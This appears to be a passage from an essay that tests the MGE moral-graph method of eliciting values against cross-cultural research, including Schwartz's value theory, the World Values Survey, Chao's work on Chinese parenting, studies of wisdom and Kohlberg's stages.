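Translators have to decide which of these ideas to ask about. Scholars often compare "meaning in life" with the Japanese word *ikigai*, which combines *iki*, life, with *gai*, value or worth. According to *Understanding the Connection Among Ikigai, Well-Being, and Home Robot Acceptance*, the word's senses range from purpose and self-actualisation to joy in daily life. *A Context‐Informed Evolutionary Concept Analysis of Ikigai in Later Life* distinguishes ikigai from meaning and purpose because it combines valued sources, everyday vitality, an orientation to the future and a sense of life's worth. That list doesn't include coherence, so someone could presumably have plenty of ikigai without thinking that their life made much sense.

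Kamiya, whom many regard as the mother of ikigai research, distinguished the feeling, *ikigai-kan*, from its object or source, *ikigai tai-sho*. A grandmother's *ikigai tai-sho* might be her grandson, and her *ikigai-kan* might be the lift she feels when he visits. In MGE, a values card would instead record what she looks for while he is there, perhaps the moments when he forgets to be polite. An interviewer who asked only about her ikigai would learn that she has a grandson but would still need to find out what she looks for during his visits.

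*Finding ikigai* reports that English has no exact equivalent for "ikigai" but that Americans have a parallel sense of "what one most deeply lives for". *An Integrated Cognitive-Motivational Model of Ikigai (Purpose in Life) in the Workplace* suggests that the word may be hard to translate because the Japanese self is more contextual and social than the American one. Its evidence includes Hofstede's country scores, which are now outdated.

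The anthropologist Gordon Mathews, who interviewed Japanese and Americans for *What Makes Life Worth Living?* (1996), described a dispute in Japan over whether ikigai comes from commitment to one's group or from self-realisation. In *Meaning of Life According to a Japanese Sample*, Takano and Wong asked 103 people in Japan to describe an ideal meaningful life in their own language. The respondents had no trouble with the idea, and their answers yielded ten themes, including achievement and intimacy. One theme combined authenticity with responsibility, so respondents didn't have to choose between being true to themselves and meeting their obligations.

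Some European words would work less well in MGE than *ikigai*. The usual German translation of "meaningful" is *sinnvoll*, which also means "sensible", so a German driver can call winter tyres *sinnvoll*. The word used in an MGE interview is supposed to pick out what people care about beyond its usefulness, but *sinnvoll* also covers things that are merely useful.

### Whether the interview needs the word

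MGE's defenders can reply that the method doesn't need a shared word for meaning. The definition of a constitutive attentional policy doesn't include such a word, the chatbot mostly asks people what they paid attention to, and Edelman's test about sending a clone works without the word. This is a good reply, but the method still relies partly on the word in at least three places.

One effect of translating "meaningful" could be that participants choose a different episode to discuss, which could change the whole conversation. When participants offer a slogan, Klingefjord and colleagues' chatbot asks about meaningful choices they have made. The nurse might talk about deciding to become a nurse if she heard a word closer to "purposeful", or about buying her first car if she heard one closer to "satisfying", and never mention her father.

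The word "meaningful" can also appear in the middle of an interview. In the transcript that Klingefjord and colleagues publish in full, an American Christian remembers a time when she thought she was pregnant. The chatbot asks her whether any feelings, thoughts or moments stand out as "particularly meaningful". She replies that she thinks of how others would feel, and that her fear and worry stood out. She seems to have taken "meaningful" to mean something like "vivid".

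The chatbot then lists fear and worry among the things she attends to when making decisions. Neither is on her final card, which has feelings of loyalty and blessing instead. Later questions cleared up the misunderstanding, which supports the defenders' reply, at least for a patient interview in English. The exchange also shows that the word can be misunderstood even when no foreign culture is involved.

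Participants don't see the third place, which is the prompt for GPT-4's stories. The prompt calls for a "shared meaningful thing" that links the two values. The language model therefore determines what counts as meaningful here, even if the interview is translated into Hausa.

A translator could easily remove the word from the chatbot's questions, but "living well" would be harder to remove because the definition depends on it. The answers from Taiwan show how easily people can take a question about a good life as one about a comfortable life. None of these surveys tested whether people distinguish what they cherish from what is merely useful.

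A small study could test Edelman's account across cultures. Researchers could ask people in Kochi, Lagos and Osaka to list what they attended to on an occasion that mattered to them, and then to sort the list twice, once by the local word for "meaningful" and once by what they would hand over to a clone. In Osaka, the researchers would first have to choose among several Japanese words for "meaningful". If Edelman is right, the two results should match.

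## What Schwartz's theory and the World Values Survey show about shared values

Pew let people answer in their own words, which makes the answers hard to compare between countries. Two older research programmes ask everyone the same questions. Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, has people rate a list of values or compare themselves with short descriptions of other people. The World Values Survey, which social scientists have run since 1981, covers religion, family, sex, politics and many other topics. Both programmes have surveyed people in Nigeria and China, where nobody has yet tried MGE. This makes them an obvious place to look for values that people everywhere share, although neither uses MGE's definition of "value".

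### Goals or criteria

Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, his chapter for the European Social Survey, gives obedience and honesty as examples, because both can matter at work, in sport, in politics and among friends. Norms and attitudes are narrower, since they usually concern particular acts or objects. People also rank their values, and their conduct depends on trade-offs between them. Someone who goes to church, for example, may be putting tradition and security ahead of pleasure and independence.

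Klingefjord and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, calling values "highly contextual" and tracing much of the disagreement about them to people's circumstances, such as whether someone is single or has a family of 12. They also exclude goals, whereas Schwartz defines values as goals. The psychologist Milton Rokeach had counted both goals and ways of acting as values, but Schwartz found no good reason to include ways of acting. A values card describes how someone approaches a certain kind of choice, so it looks much more like Rokeach's ways of acting than Schwartz's goals.

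The definitions are compatible if they describe different things. The nurse from Kerala may care about her family's welfare wherever she is, yet look for one thing when her father is frightened and another when her brother asks for money. Schwartz measures how much she cares about her family compared with, say, success or pleasure, while MGE records what she looks for in each situation. But Schwartz's approach requires her priorities to stay fairly stable. *Revisiting the trans-situationality of values* points out that researchers tend to take this stability for granted, while some cross-cultural work questions it. If she puts obedience first at home and independence first on the ward, a single rating of each value won't describe her priorities well in either place.

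### Ten values in a circle

Schwartz derived ten basic values from three needs that every society must meet: people's biological needs, coordination with one another, and the survival of groups.

| Value | Goal | Examples from the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently | Creativity, freedom, choosing own goals |
| Stimulation | Excitement and novelty | A varied life, daring |
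| Hedonism | Pleasure | Enjoying life |
| Achievement | Success by society's standards | Ambition, influence |
| Power | Status and control over people and resources | Wealth, authority |
| Security | Safety and stability | Family security, social order |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that could harm others or break social expectations | Obedience, politeness, honouring parents and elders |
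| Tradition | Acceptance of the customs of one's culture or religion | Devoutness, humility |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | Helpfulness, honesty, loyalty, responsibility |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Social justice, broad-mindedness, wisdom |

The values form a circle, so universalism is also next to self-direction. Neighbouring values are easy to pursue together, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Seeking power often means neglecting other people's welfare, and seeking novelty means breaking with custom. The circle has two broad oppositions: self-direction and stimulation against security, conformity and tradition, and power and achievement against universalism and benevolence.

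Schwartz introduced the theory in 1992 and tested the circle with a statistical method that maps the questionnaire's items, placing two items close together if people who rate one highly tend to rate the other highly too. By the time of the European proposal, Schwartz had maps for 210 samples from 67 countries, with 64,271 respondents, and the same basic arrangement appeared in nearly all of them. The maps show which values go together but don't measure which ones people put first, so a country that ranks tradition first could produce the same circle as one that ranks it last.

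Schwartz's circle of values fits some countries better than others. In *The Value Structure in Socioeconomically Less Developed European Countries*, Strack and Dobewall analysed 98 samples from 33 countries and found that the circle flattens into an ellipse in the less developed ones, so values on its two long sides are less opposed to each other than the theory predicts.

Scholars disagree about whether ten values are enough. Researchers in 18 countries added items that they thought the questionnaire lacked, and the additions correlated with the existing values as Schwartz expected. Sharma (2022), in *Reinventing the universal structure of human values*, argues from two studies with 709 respondents that the questionnaire needs specifically Indian values. Schwartz and Sharma could both be right, because a new item can correlate with an old one without meaning the same thing, as height correlates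 with weight.

Schwartz's scheme splits duty between two values, which is its most awkward feature for a cross-cultural test of MGE. It puts honouring parents and elders under conformity, and loyalty and responsibility under benevolence. Schwartz writes in *Basic Human Values* that benevolence gives people an internalised reason to cooperate, while conformity leads them to cooperate to avoid bad consequences for themselves. The nurse who cares for her father because she owes it to him, without fearing what anyone will say, would have to rate her reason partly under conformity, which implies fear. The autonomy questionnaire had the same problem when it combined "I should" with guilt and shame.

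### A shared ranking and its exceptions

In Schwartz's original questionnaire, people rate 56 or 57 values as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 for "opposed to my principles" to 7 for supreme importance. Schwartz and Bardi (2001) used it in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* to study what countries have in common. They analyzed representative or nearly representative samples from 13 countries, and checked the results against about 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 countries and 19,000 students in 54.

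On average, all three groups put benevolence first, with self-direction and universalism close behind, and power last. The ratings in each of the 13 countries were correlated with the average of the others, with a mean correlation of 0.92 and a range from 0.80 in Chile to 0.97 among white South Africans. Schwartz and Bardi tentatively suggest that this is because societies depend above all on people cooperating with those close to them, which benevolence supports and the pursuit of power disrupts.

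Societies' value rankings can correlate highly and still differ considerably. In 1992, 149 teachers in Singapore rated security first and benevolence a close second. Their benevolence score was only average, because nearly everyone rates benevolence highly, so it does not suggest a society unusually concerned with other people's welfare. The teachers were unusual in rating security, conformity and tradition about one standard deviation above the international norm, and self-direction one and a half below it. American students put benevolence first, which is common, but they rated achievement 1.7 standard deviations above the norm and universalism 1.7 below it.

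Researchers who run MGE abroad can expect something similar. Cards about kindness to friends and relatives will probably do well in any country, so researchers will learn little about a country from those cards' success until they have graphs from other countries for comparison.

The main exception to the shared ranking is in Africa, where the student samples correlated with the worldwide average at only 0.73. In every Black African sample of teachers or students, people rated conformity highest and gave self-direction unusually little importance, and students in Fiji and the Philippines did the same. Schwartz and Bardi suggest this comes from growing up in crowded households, averaging more than ten people, where life depends on clear rules and children have little privacy. If so, Klingefjord and colleagues chose a fitting example when they used a family of 12 to show how circumstances shape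 values.

In six of the 123 samples, however, several of the ten values could not be told apart. These samples came from Fiji, Namibia, Nigeria, Thailand and Uganda, so the questionnaire worked worst in some of the places where its results were most distinctive. Schwartz and Bardi reply that the African samples agreed closely with one another, at 0.92 for teachers and 0.94 for students. Random answers wouldn't produce such agreement, but a shared difficulty with the questionnaire could.

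### Replacing the questionnaire and keeping the theory

Schwartz attributed the poor results to the task being too abstract. Respondents had to judge words such as "social justice" out of context and rate them on a nine-point scale, which is easier for people who have spent years taking tests. *Integrating Turkish Work and Achievement Goals With Schwartz's Human Values* reports that the questionnaire had also failed to support the theory among Black South African university students and Ugandan teachers, so it could fail even with well-educated respondents.

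The replacement, the Portrait Values Questionnaire, measures values without mentioning them. Each item is a portrait of a person in a sentence or two, for instance someone who likes to think up new ideas and do things in an original way. Respondents answer the question "How much like you is this person?" by ticking one of six boxes, from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". Schwartz's team wrote the portraits in Hebrew and English together and simplified the language until 11-year-olds in Uganda, Canada and Israel understood every item.

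Schwartz deliberately had respondents compare the portrait with themselves, so that they would consider only what it describes. People who compare themselves with a portrait tend to think of their many other characteristics, fail to find them in the portrait, and overlook the resemblance. In a footnote, Schwartz adds that this reasoning assumes people know themselves better than they know others, which may not be true of immigrants to Europe or people from rural areas. MGE relies more heavily on this assumption, since all its questions except the one about a role model ask people to describe their own attention.

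In *Extending the cross-cultural validity of the theory of basic human values*, Schwartz, Melech and colleagues (2001) tested the portraits on 3,210 South Africans, 5,867 Italians, 840 Ugandan girls aged 13 and 14, and 200 Israeli students. The answers in South Africa, Italy and Uganda formed a structure similar to the predicted circle. A few values were still not clearly separated among Black South Africans and Ugandan girls, but Schwartz reports much better results than the old questionnaire had given in those countries. The Israeli students completed both the portraits and the old questionnaire, and their scores on the two correlated at 0.67 for security, 0.60 for power, 0.50 for tradition and 0.44 for conformity. The two instruments therefore measure related things, though the relation is rather loose for conformity.

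Later work mostly supports the portraits. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a 2026 review, found that they performed best among the questionnaires based on Schwartz's theory. However, *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* describes earlier attempts to validate the theory in China as inconsistent, and tests a newer set of portraits based on a 2012 revision of the theory that has 19 values. These portraits are meant to work for anyone over the age of about 11, including people without Western schooling.

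If the interview goes badly in Kano, MGE's inventors could follow this precedent by changing the questions and keeping their definition of a value. But researchers can protect any theory from disappointing results by blaming the instrument. Schwartz's change was legitimate because the portraits were tested in populations where the theory had failed before and could have failed again. A revised MGE interview would have to face the same kind of test. If people in Kano still didn't recognise themselves in their cards after several honest attempts at better questions, the problem would more likely be the definition.

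### Values of persons and values of countries

Schwartz has a separate theory for comparing whole societies, set out in Schwartz (2006), in *A theory of cultural value orientations*. It starts from three problems that every society has to solve and describes opposite ways of solving each:

- **Embeddedness against autonomy.** Embedded cultures expect people to find meaning through relationships and a shared way of life. Autonomous cultures encourage people to find it in what makes them unique, either by pursuing their own ideas (intellectual autonomy) or by seeking enjoyable experiences (affective autonomy).
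- **Hierarchy against egalitarianism.** Hierarchical cultures get people to behave responsibly by giving them roles with obligations attached. Egalitarian ones teach people to see one another as equals and to help by choice.
- **Mastery against harmony.** Cultures of mastery encourage people to change the world to suit their goals. Cultures of harmony encourage people to fit into it.

Autonomy has two forms, so there are seven orientations in all. The wording of the first two contrasts closely fits the worry about MGE, because interviewing someone alone about a meaningful choice treats them much as an autonomous, egalitarian culture would.

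Schwartz needed a separate theory for countries because values that go together in individuals may not go together in countries. For example, people who rate wisdom highly tend to care about tolerance and justice as well, so wisdom belongs to universalism in the individual theory. In the country theory it belongs to embeddedness, because the countries where people rate wisdom most highly tend to be those that stress obedience and respect for tradition. A Nigerian who prizes wisdom could well be one of the more tolerant people in her town, even though someone who knew only the country scores might expect her to be a traditionalist.

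### The World Values Survey and its map

The World Values Survey has interviewed about 450,000 people in 105 countries over seven rounds, using samples meant to represent each country's adults. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used it to draw a well-known map of the world's cultures. The map's vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values. Countries score as traditional if many people say that God is very important in their lives, that abortion is never justifiable, that they are proud of their nationality, that there should be more respect for authority, and that children should learn obedience and faith rather than independence and determination.

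The horizontal axis runs from survival to self-expression. A country moves towards self-expression if more of its people say they have signed petitions, trust others, are happy, think homosexuality can be justified, and put free speech and a say in government above order and stable prices. *Cultural values and digital gap* uses the 2023 map, which sorts countries into eight groups. Nigeria is in the African-Islamic group and China is in the Confucian one.

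Several of these items aren't values by anyone's definition. Happiness is a state of mind, and trusting others may reflect only how trustworthy they are. Schwartz also objects that answers to the questions about national priorities change with the news. When researchers replaced "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs", the number of people who counted as materialists changed substantially, and unemployment and inflation affected answers to the two versions differently. Support for giving people more say in government is supposed to indicate openness, but in one Israeli sample it was highest among conservatives, probably because they opposed the government of the day.

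Economic theories of culture depend heavily on this map. Inglehart argued that as countries grow richer and safer, their people care less about survival and more about self-expression. Welzel later reworked the axes into secular values and "emancipative" values, which favour individual freedom over obedience to the group.

### Whether the same answer means the same thing

Anyone who places countries on a map assumes that the questions work in the same way everywhere. Suppose that people's answers to a question follow a simple rule:

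$$\text{answer} = a + b \times \text{value}$$

Here the value is how willing someone is to let others live as they choose, from 0 to 10, and the question is how far divorce can be justified. $b$ is how strongly the answer depends on the value, and $a$ is the effect of everything else that raises or lowers all the answers in a country.

Suppose average tolerance is 6 in two countries. In the first, $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, so the average answer is 6. In the second, divorced women usually lose their homes, so even very tolerant people hesitate to approve of divorce. If $a = -2$ and $b = 1$ there, the average answer is 4. A researcher would report a two-point gap in tolerance, even though the two countries are equally tolerant on average.

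Comparisons within each country would still be sound, because a one-point difference in the value produces a one-point difference in the answer in both countries. The researcher could still ask whether educated people are more tolerant than others in each country. If $b$ were only 0.5 in the second country, a four-point difference in tolerance would appear as only two points in the answers, and this comparison would fail too. Statisticians call it metric equivalence when $b$ is the same in every country, and scalar equivalence when $a$ is the same too. Only scalar equivalence justifies comparing national averages.

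Schwartz's portraits have had trouble meeting this standard. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* summarises studies of the 21 portraits in the European Social Survey. Researchers could distinguish seven values instead of ten, and these had metric but not scalar equivalence. The circle is still fairly reliable because it depends on how answers correlate within a country, but rankings of countries on a value are much less reliable.

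The World Values Survey caused a sharper dispute. In *Value Orientations From the World Values Survey* (2016), José Alemán and Dwayne Woods tested the survey's main dimensions and concluded that they were comparable only among a small number of rich democracies. Welzel and Inglehart replied in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2016) that the critics had applied the wrong test. They argued that the components of an index need not correlate within every country, and gave the example of an index of social status that combines income and education. They would instead test whether national scores predict the outcomes expected under the theory, such as democracy.

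Welzel, Inglehart and two colleagues later added that correlations must shrink when nearly everyone gives the same answer. Suppose that 2% of people in a country accept abortion and 50% accept divorce. Even if everyone who accepts abortion also accepts divorce, the two answers can correlate at no more than 0.14. In a country where half the people accept each, the correlation could reach 1. A low correlation therefore doesn't prove that people understand the questions differently.

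In *The Index of Emancipative Values*, Boris Sokolov (2018) retested Welzel's index and found it misspecified as a measure for comparing countries, even with newer methods that tolerate small differences between them.

Welzel and Inglehart have a fair case if the aim is to predict which countries will become democracies, since a crude index may do that well. The critics' point matters more for MGE, because a developer needs to know what a person in Lagos means by an answer. A correlation between countries' average scores and their forms of government doesn't help with that.

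### Countries growing apart

Inglehart's theory suggests that values should converge as poorer countries catch up. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, tested this using 40 questions asked in every round of the World Values Survey from 1981 to 2022. They used answers from 406,185 people in the 76 countries that had taken part more than once. For each question, they put the national averages on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured how much they varied between countries in each round.

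The spread between countries grew for 27 of the 40 questions. It grew by 141% for whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61% for whether euthanasia is, and 42% for whether children should learn obedience. Most of this growth came from rich Western countries moving away from the rest. When Australians first took part, 39% chose obedience as an important quality in a child, compared with 32% of Pakistanis in their first survey. In the most recent surveys, 18% of Australians and 49% of Pakistanis chose it.

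Countries' values can also diverge while moving in the same direction. *Cultures and Persons* reports Welzel's finding that emancipative values rose in almost every country, but faster in knowledge economies than in traditional ones. Between 2000 and about 2020, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap grew from 0.20 to 0.30. Both places had roughly doubled their income per person from a similar starting point, which is evidence against the idea that wealth has the same effect everywhere.

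The problem of equivalence affects this study less than it affects the map. If $a$ is lower in Pakistan for some lasting reason, it lowers the first and last averages equally and does not affect the change between them. A difference in $b$ would still distort the size of the change, as would a shift in a question's meaning over the years. Jackson and Medvedev also warn that a different set of questions might give a different result. The divergence has slowed, with no significant difference between the 2000s and the 2010s in the 33 countries with data for both.

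Neighbouring countries have become more alike in their values. The link between geographical closeness and similarity of values rose from 0.16 in the survey's first round to 0.35 in the seventh. *Shared and Divergent Value Structures in Southeast Asia* (Bañez, 2026) analysed six countries both separately and together, and found three fairly consistent dimensions, although particular questions worked differently across countries.

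Such changes seem to take years. Pasin, Szekely and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence from 43 countries that disease leaves cultures unchanged in the short-term*, compared nearly 30,000 people surveyed just before and just after COVID-19 began to spread. Norms about hygiene changed quickly, but broad attitudes such as collectivism and traditionalism did not. Three quarters of the participants were students and the study covered only a few months, but the result suggests that a moral graph would not go out of date with every crisis. It might go out of date over two decades, since the share of people in Hong Kong who wanted children to learn responsibility rose from 19% to 52% between 2000 and 2021.

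MGE's inventors could say that none of this is about values in their sense. People who answer "Is divorce justifiable?" give a verdict on a kind of act, and the inventors' theory predicts that people with opposite verdicts often care about similar things. An Australian father who wants an independent daughter and a Pakistani father who wants an obedient one might both watch for signs that she considers how her actions affect others, or they might watch for quite different things. The survey can't distinguish these cases because it records only the verdicts.

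The theory will have its hardest test on the seven World Values Survey questions where countries have diverged most. One of these is abortion, which was also the subject of one of the three scenarios in the American trial. Participants in that trial disagreed about the direction of very few arrows, but this agreement may not hold when participants come from Lagos and Stockholm as well as Ohio.

### What the surveys can do for MGE

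The surveys are most straightforwardly useful for choosing whom to interview. In the latest round, similarity in wealth was the best predictor of similar values, followed by geographical closeness and then religion. A trial in five countries should therefore vary all three. Adding Canada and Australia to the United States would vary little besides geography. Jackson and Medvedev also found that people in India and South Africa disagree among themselves a great deal, so a sample from Mumbai couldn't represent India. Ralston, Egri and colleagues (2011) provide scores on Schwartz's dimensions for 50 societies, but they surveyed business managers and professionals, who may resemble their counterparts abroad more than farmers at home.

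Researchers could also find what a moral graph lacks by sorting its cards into Schwartz's ten values. Under his rule, an item belongs to a basic value if acting on it promotes that value's goal. One of the three honesty cards that Klingefjord and colleagues print is "Embodied Authenticity". Its author looks for chances to speak from the heart even when this feels risky, and for a sense of settledness when words and actions match an inner truth. The card's goal is to think and act from oneself, so it belongs to self-direction.

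"Honest Exchange" involves making room for the other person's knowledge, so it comes under benevolence if that person is a friend and under universalism if it could be anyone. "Epistemic Humility" falls between universalism, which includes broad-mindedness, and self-direction, which includes curiosity. Schwartz's questionnaire has a single item for honesty and classifies it under benevolence, and "Honest Exchange" is the only one of these values that could fit there.

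Sorting a whole graph this way would show which parts of the circle have no cards. Suppose a trial in Nigeria produced many cards for benevolence and self-direction but none for conformity, the value that Nigerian teachers and students rated highest. The chatbot might have turned every mention of obedience into something else, or the scenarios might not have called for obedience. Or Nigerians might think obedience is important without regarding it as part of living well, in which case MGE would be right to leave it out. Researchers could reread the transcripts to find out which explanation is correct, but without the survey they might never notice the gap.

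The surveys don't show how a model should answer someone. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) make this point about questionnaires in general in their position paper *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture*. Someone who scores high on caring about harm might add up harms across everyone affected, refuse ever to use one person for another's benefit, or ask what a compassionate person would do. These approaches can lead to different decisions in the same case.

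The Christian girl who asks ChatGPT about her pregnancy is such a case. Two women in Lagos might both give benevolence the highest possible rating. One would want the reply to help the girl tell her mother, because she thinks a daughter shouldn't go through this alone. The other would first want to know whether the girl would be safe if her mother found out. A developer who had only their ratings would have no reason to expect the women to want different replies.

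## Who decides that one value is wiser than another

If the two women in Lagos turned their wishes for the pregnant girl into values cards, one card would describe attending to whether she has to go through this alone, and the other to whether she is safe at home. Other participants would then read a story by GPT-4 about someone who moved from one value to the other, and vote on whether that person became wiser. The outcome could therefore depend on who votes and how GPT-4 tells the story.

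### From discipline to curiosity

Klingefjord and colleagues print one such upgrade in full, from the parenting scenario in which a 10-year-old won't do his homework. The context is "When motivation is an issue". The less wise card, "Inspiring Discipline", directs attention to role models of discipline, strategies for instilling it and the sense of achievement from disciplined actions. The wiser card, "Igniting Curiosity", directs attention to moments when someone's eyes light up and to chances to guide them towards their passions.

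To connect discipline and curiosity, GPT-4 first stated that both were really about achievement and personal growth. It added that curiosity can serve these better than discipline alone. In the story that participants read, the narrator used to stick to routines and push for achievement but often felt exhausted. Then a chat with a friend about astronomy led to hours of happy reading that required no discipline. Participants agreed that the narrator had become wiser.

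Klingefjord and colleagues found no gain in wisdom between igniting curiosity and fostering a healthy family environment. They call a move between the two a shift in focus, because each value serves a different good. An arrow from one value to a wiser one therefore requires a single good that both serve, and its direction can depend on that good, which GPT-4 chose in this study.

The story also has little to do with the boy. It is about an adult's hobby. The boy already spends hours on something that interests him, and his parent's problem is his homework.

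Would Chinese parents have judged the same value to be wiser? *Beyond Parental Control and Authoritarian Parenting Style* (Chao, 1994) compared 50 immigrant Chinese mothers, mostly from Taipei, with 50 European-American mothers. All had preschool children and lived in the Los Angeles area. Earlier research had found that European-American children of "authoritarian" parents tended to do badly at school. Chao wanted to explain why Asian-American students nevertheless had the highest grades, even though they described their parents as more authoritarian than any other group did.

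Chao argued that the word "authoritarian" misdescribes what Chinese parents do. It comes from a Protestant history of breaking a sinful child's will, and psychologists associate it with hostility. The Chinese notion of *chiao shun*, or training, means teaching a child how to behave, and it goes with great devotion from the mother. A related word, *guan*, literally means "to govern" but can also mean "to care for" or even "to love".

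The mothers rated 13 statements about training and about mothers and children from 1 to 5. These are the averages for four of them:

| Statement, in short | Chinese mothers | European-American mothers |
|---|---|---|
| Parents must begin training a child as soon as the child is ready | 4.48 | 2.30 |
| Mothers must train a child to work very hard and be disciplined | 3.96 | 2.36 |
| Mothers show love mainly by helping a child succeed, especially at school | 4.04 | 2.24 |
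| Children can improve in almost anything if they work hard | 4.32 | 3.90 |

The two groups nearly agreed that hard work pays, but they disagreed about whether a mother should train her child to work hard. The Chinese mothers believed in this training, and they also scored as high as the others on a standard scale of affection, reasoning with the child and encouraging independence.

To the European-American mothers, the word "training" often suggested something militaristic or regimented, while the Chinese mothers took it to mean rigorous teaching and approved of it. A card called "Inspiring Discipline" could easily divide voters in the same way before they read the story.

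A mother who believes in training could accept GPT-4's premise that both values serve achievement and still think it ranked them in the wrong order. Chao describes early training in hard work as one way to foster a child's own motivation, and says that parents provide the drive when the child's is not enough. By MGE's definition, curiosity is wiser only if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs discipline in that context, but this mother would still need discipline whenever the evening's homework was dull.

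She wouldn't necessarily reverse the arrow, because a disciplined child may still need someone to notice what interests him. She might prefer a third card about working closely and affectionately with a child until he wants to do the work himself, with arrows to it from the other two. A moral graph can include such a card, but a participant would have to submit it first.

She could also reject the premise. According to Chao, training aims at family harmony and meeting the expectations of family and society, as well as success at school. If GPT-4 had written that both cards were really about becoming someone the family can rely on, there would have been a stronger case for calling discipline the wiser value.

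None of this proves that the arrow would fail in China. Chao's mothers were well educated, lived in California and answered in English, and Chao never asked them to weigh discipline against curiosity. Some later research suggests that the arrow could do better there than in the United States. According to *A passion for passion*, a preprint on motivation in education, faculty at Chinese and Japanese universities ranked passion higher as a criterion for selecting students than American faculty did. Across 24 societies, teachers in more individualist countries reported doing less to build their students' confidence and interest. This is surprising because passion seems to predict performance better in individualist countries than in collectivist ones.

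Professors choose among young people who have already done years of schoolwork, so unlike the parent of a 10-year-old, they can take discipline for granted. The same person in Shanghai might vote for discipline for a 10-year-old and passion for a 20-year-old. The context "When motivation is an issue" covers both ages.

### A shared idea of wisdom

There is now fairly good evidence that people share much of their concept of wisdom. They could still disagree about which values are wiser, just as two judges can agree that a good judge is impartial and still decide the same case differently.

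Rudnev, Barrett and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions of wisdom perception across twelve countries on five continents*, asked people to imagine others facing a difficult choice with no clear right answer. Participants compared ten individuals, including a scientist, a teacher and themselves, two at a time. For each pair, they said who would be more likely to do each of 19 things, such as think logically or care for others' feelings. They then rated how wise each individual was.

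Answers from all eight cultural regions in the study fell into the same two groups. Rudnev and colleagues call the first reflective orientation, which includes thinking before acting, controlling one's emotions and drawing on past experience. The second, socio-emotional awareness, includes caring about other people's feelings and recognising that one might be wrong. Participants rated people wisest when they considered them strong in both. They gave the lowest ratings to people they considered unreflective, even though they saw those people as moderately aware of feelings.

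Rudnev and colleagues expected larger differences between cultures than they found. The 19 characteristics related to the two dimensions in much the same way across the cultures studied, with three exceptions. Two of the exceptions were paying attention to nature or divinity, which related to them differently in a Meitei sample from India and in Zulu and Sepedi samples from South Africa, and considering someone else's perspective, which the Chinese participants linked to awareness of feelings and the Indian participants to reflection. The study used convenience samples, so they don't represent whole countries.

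The study also found that people in different cultures rated the same individuals similarly on reflection but less similarly on socio-emotional awareness. This difference could affect how readers judge GPT-4's story. Most would probably recognise the astronomer as reflective for thinking about what went wrong and changing course. But the story does not mention anyone who depended on the routines the narrator gave up, and a reader who looks for awareness of others might want to know whether anyone did before calling the change wise.

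Rudnev and colleagues studied wise people, whereas MGE compares values. A grandmother in Wuhan and one in Ohio, both thoughtful, experienced and kind, could give opposite advice about the homework and still consider each other wise.

MGE defines "wiser" in its own way, so participants also have to answer a narrower question than the one they see. They usually haven't made the change themselves, and they judge a fictional person who reports having made it. Klingefjord and colleagues found that Americans could make this judgment, though they concede in a footnote that people may not mean "wiser" in the intended sense. An American participant probably knows someone like the tired high achiever in the story, but a participant in Kano who doesn't would have to rely on the narrator's account.

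People may not want others to settle such questions for them. Grossmann, Rudnev and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making preferences for intuition, deliberation, friends or crowds*, compared how people in independent and interdependent societies like to make decisions. People generally preferred their own intuition or deliberation to the advice of friends or crowds, and this preference was stronger where independence mattered more to them. The finding favors an interview that asks people to consult themselves more than it favors the graph, because each arrow represents a crowd's opinion. People may be glad to learn that opinion without regarding the crowd as wiser than they are.

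### An earlier ladder of moral progress

Lawrence Kohlberg, an American psychologist, made the best-known attempt to rank moral outlooks from worse to better for all of humanity. From the 1950s, he interviewed people about dilemmas such as whether a man named Heinz should steal a drug he can't afford if his wife will die without it. He scored people on the reasons they gave, whatever their verdict.

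Kohlberg sorted the reasons into six stages. A child at the first stage worries about punishment, and at the second about what each side gets out of a deal. People at the third stage want to be good in the eyes of those close to them, and at the fourth they want to uphold the law and the social order. At the fifth they appeal to a social contract, and at the sixth to universal principles of justice. Kohlberg thought that people everywhere move through these stages in the same order, though many stop partway. Each stage keeps what was right in the one below and deals better with conflicts that the lower stage could not resolve, which is very close to a wisdom upgrade in MGE.

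John Snarey's review "Cross-Cultural Universality of Social-Moral Development" (1985) covered 45 studies from 27 countries. The studies supported the order of the lower stages well but not the upper stages, because principled reasoning was rare everywhere and absent from the samples from traditional villages. Snarey also found answers that the scoring manual didn't properly cover. Some people on Israeli kibbutzim, for instance, reasoned carefully from the equality and solidarity of the community, and others elsewhere reasoned from duties to parents. Scorers who followed the manual tended to score such answers too low.

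The anthropologist Richard Shweder objected to what Kohlberg placed at the top of his scale of moral development. In 1987, Shweder, Manamohan Mahapatra and Joan Miller argued from interviews in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar that a person can think past local convention without arriving at individual rights and a social contract. An orthodox Hindu can reason from a natural moral order in which people are born with different duties. Kohlberg's scheme would treat that reasoning as a stage on the way to liberal principles, but it may be a different endpoint of moral development.

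Miller and David Bersoff tested one such difference in 1992. In one of their dilemmas, a man carrying the rings to his best friend's wedding has lost his wallet and can get there in time only by stealing a train ticket. Across dilemmas of this sort, Indians put the duty to the friend first about twice as often as Americans. Both groups thought stealing was wrong and friends matter, but they differed about which should take priority. In MGE's terms, settling that priority would be a search for a balancing value, and two populations could each find one and still not accept the other's.

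John Gibbs, Karen Basinger, Rebecca Grime and Snarey returned to the question in 2007 with 75 studies from 23 countries, all using a questionnaire simpler than Kohlberg's interview. They concluded that people in very different societies care about many of the same things, such as keeping promises and saving lives, and that their reasoning matures in similar ways from childhood on. But their version of development has only four stages, without Kohlberg's top two. They treated the philosophical reflection he had placed there as something people may or may not go on to do.

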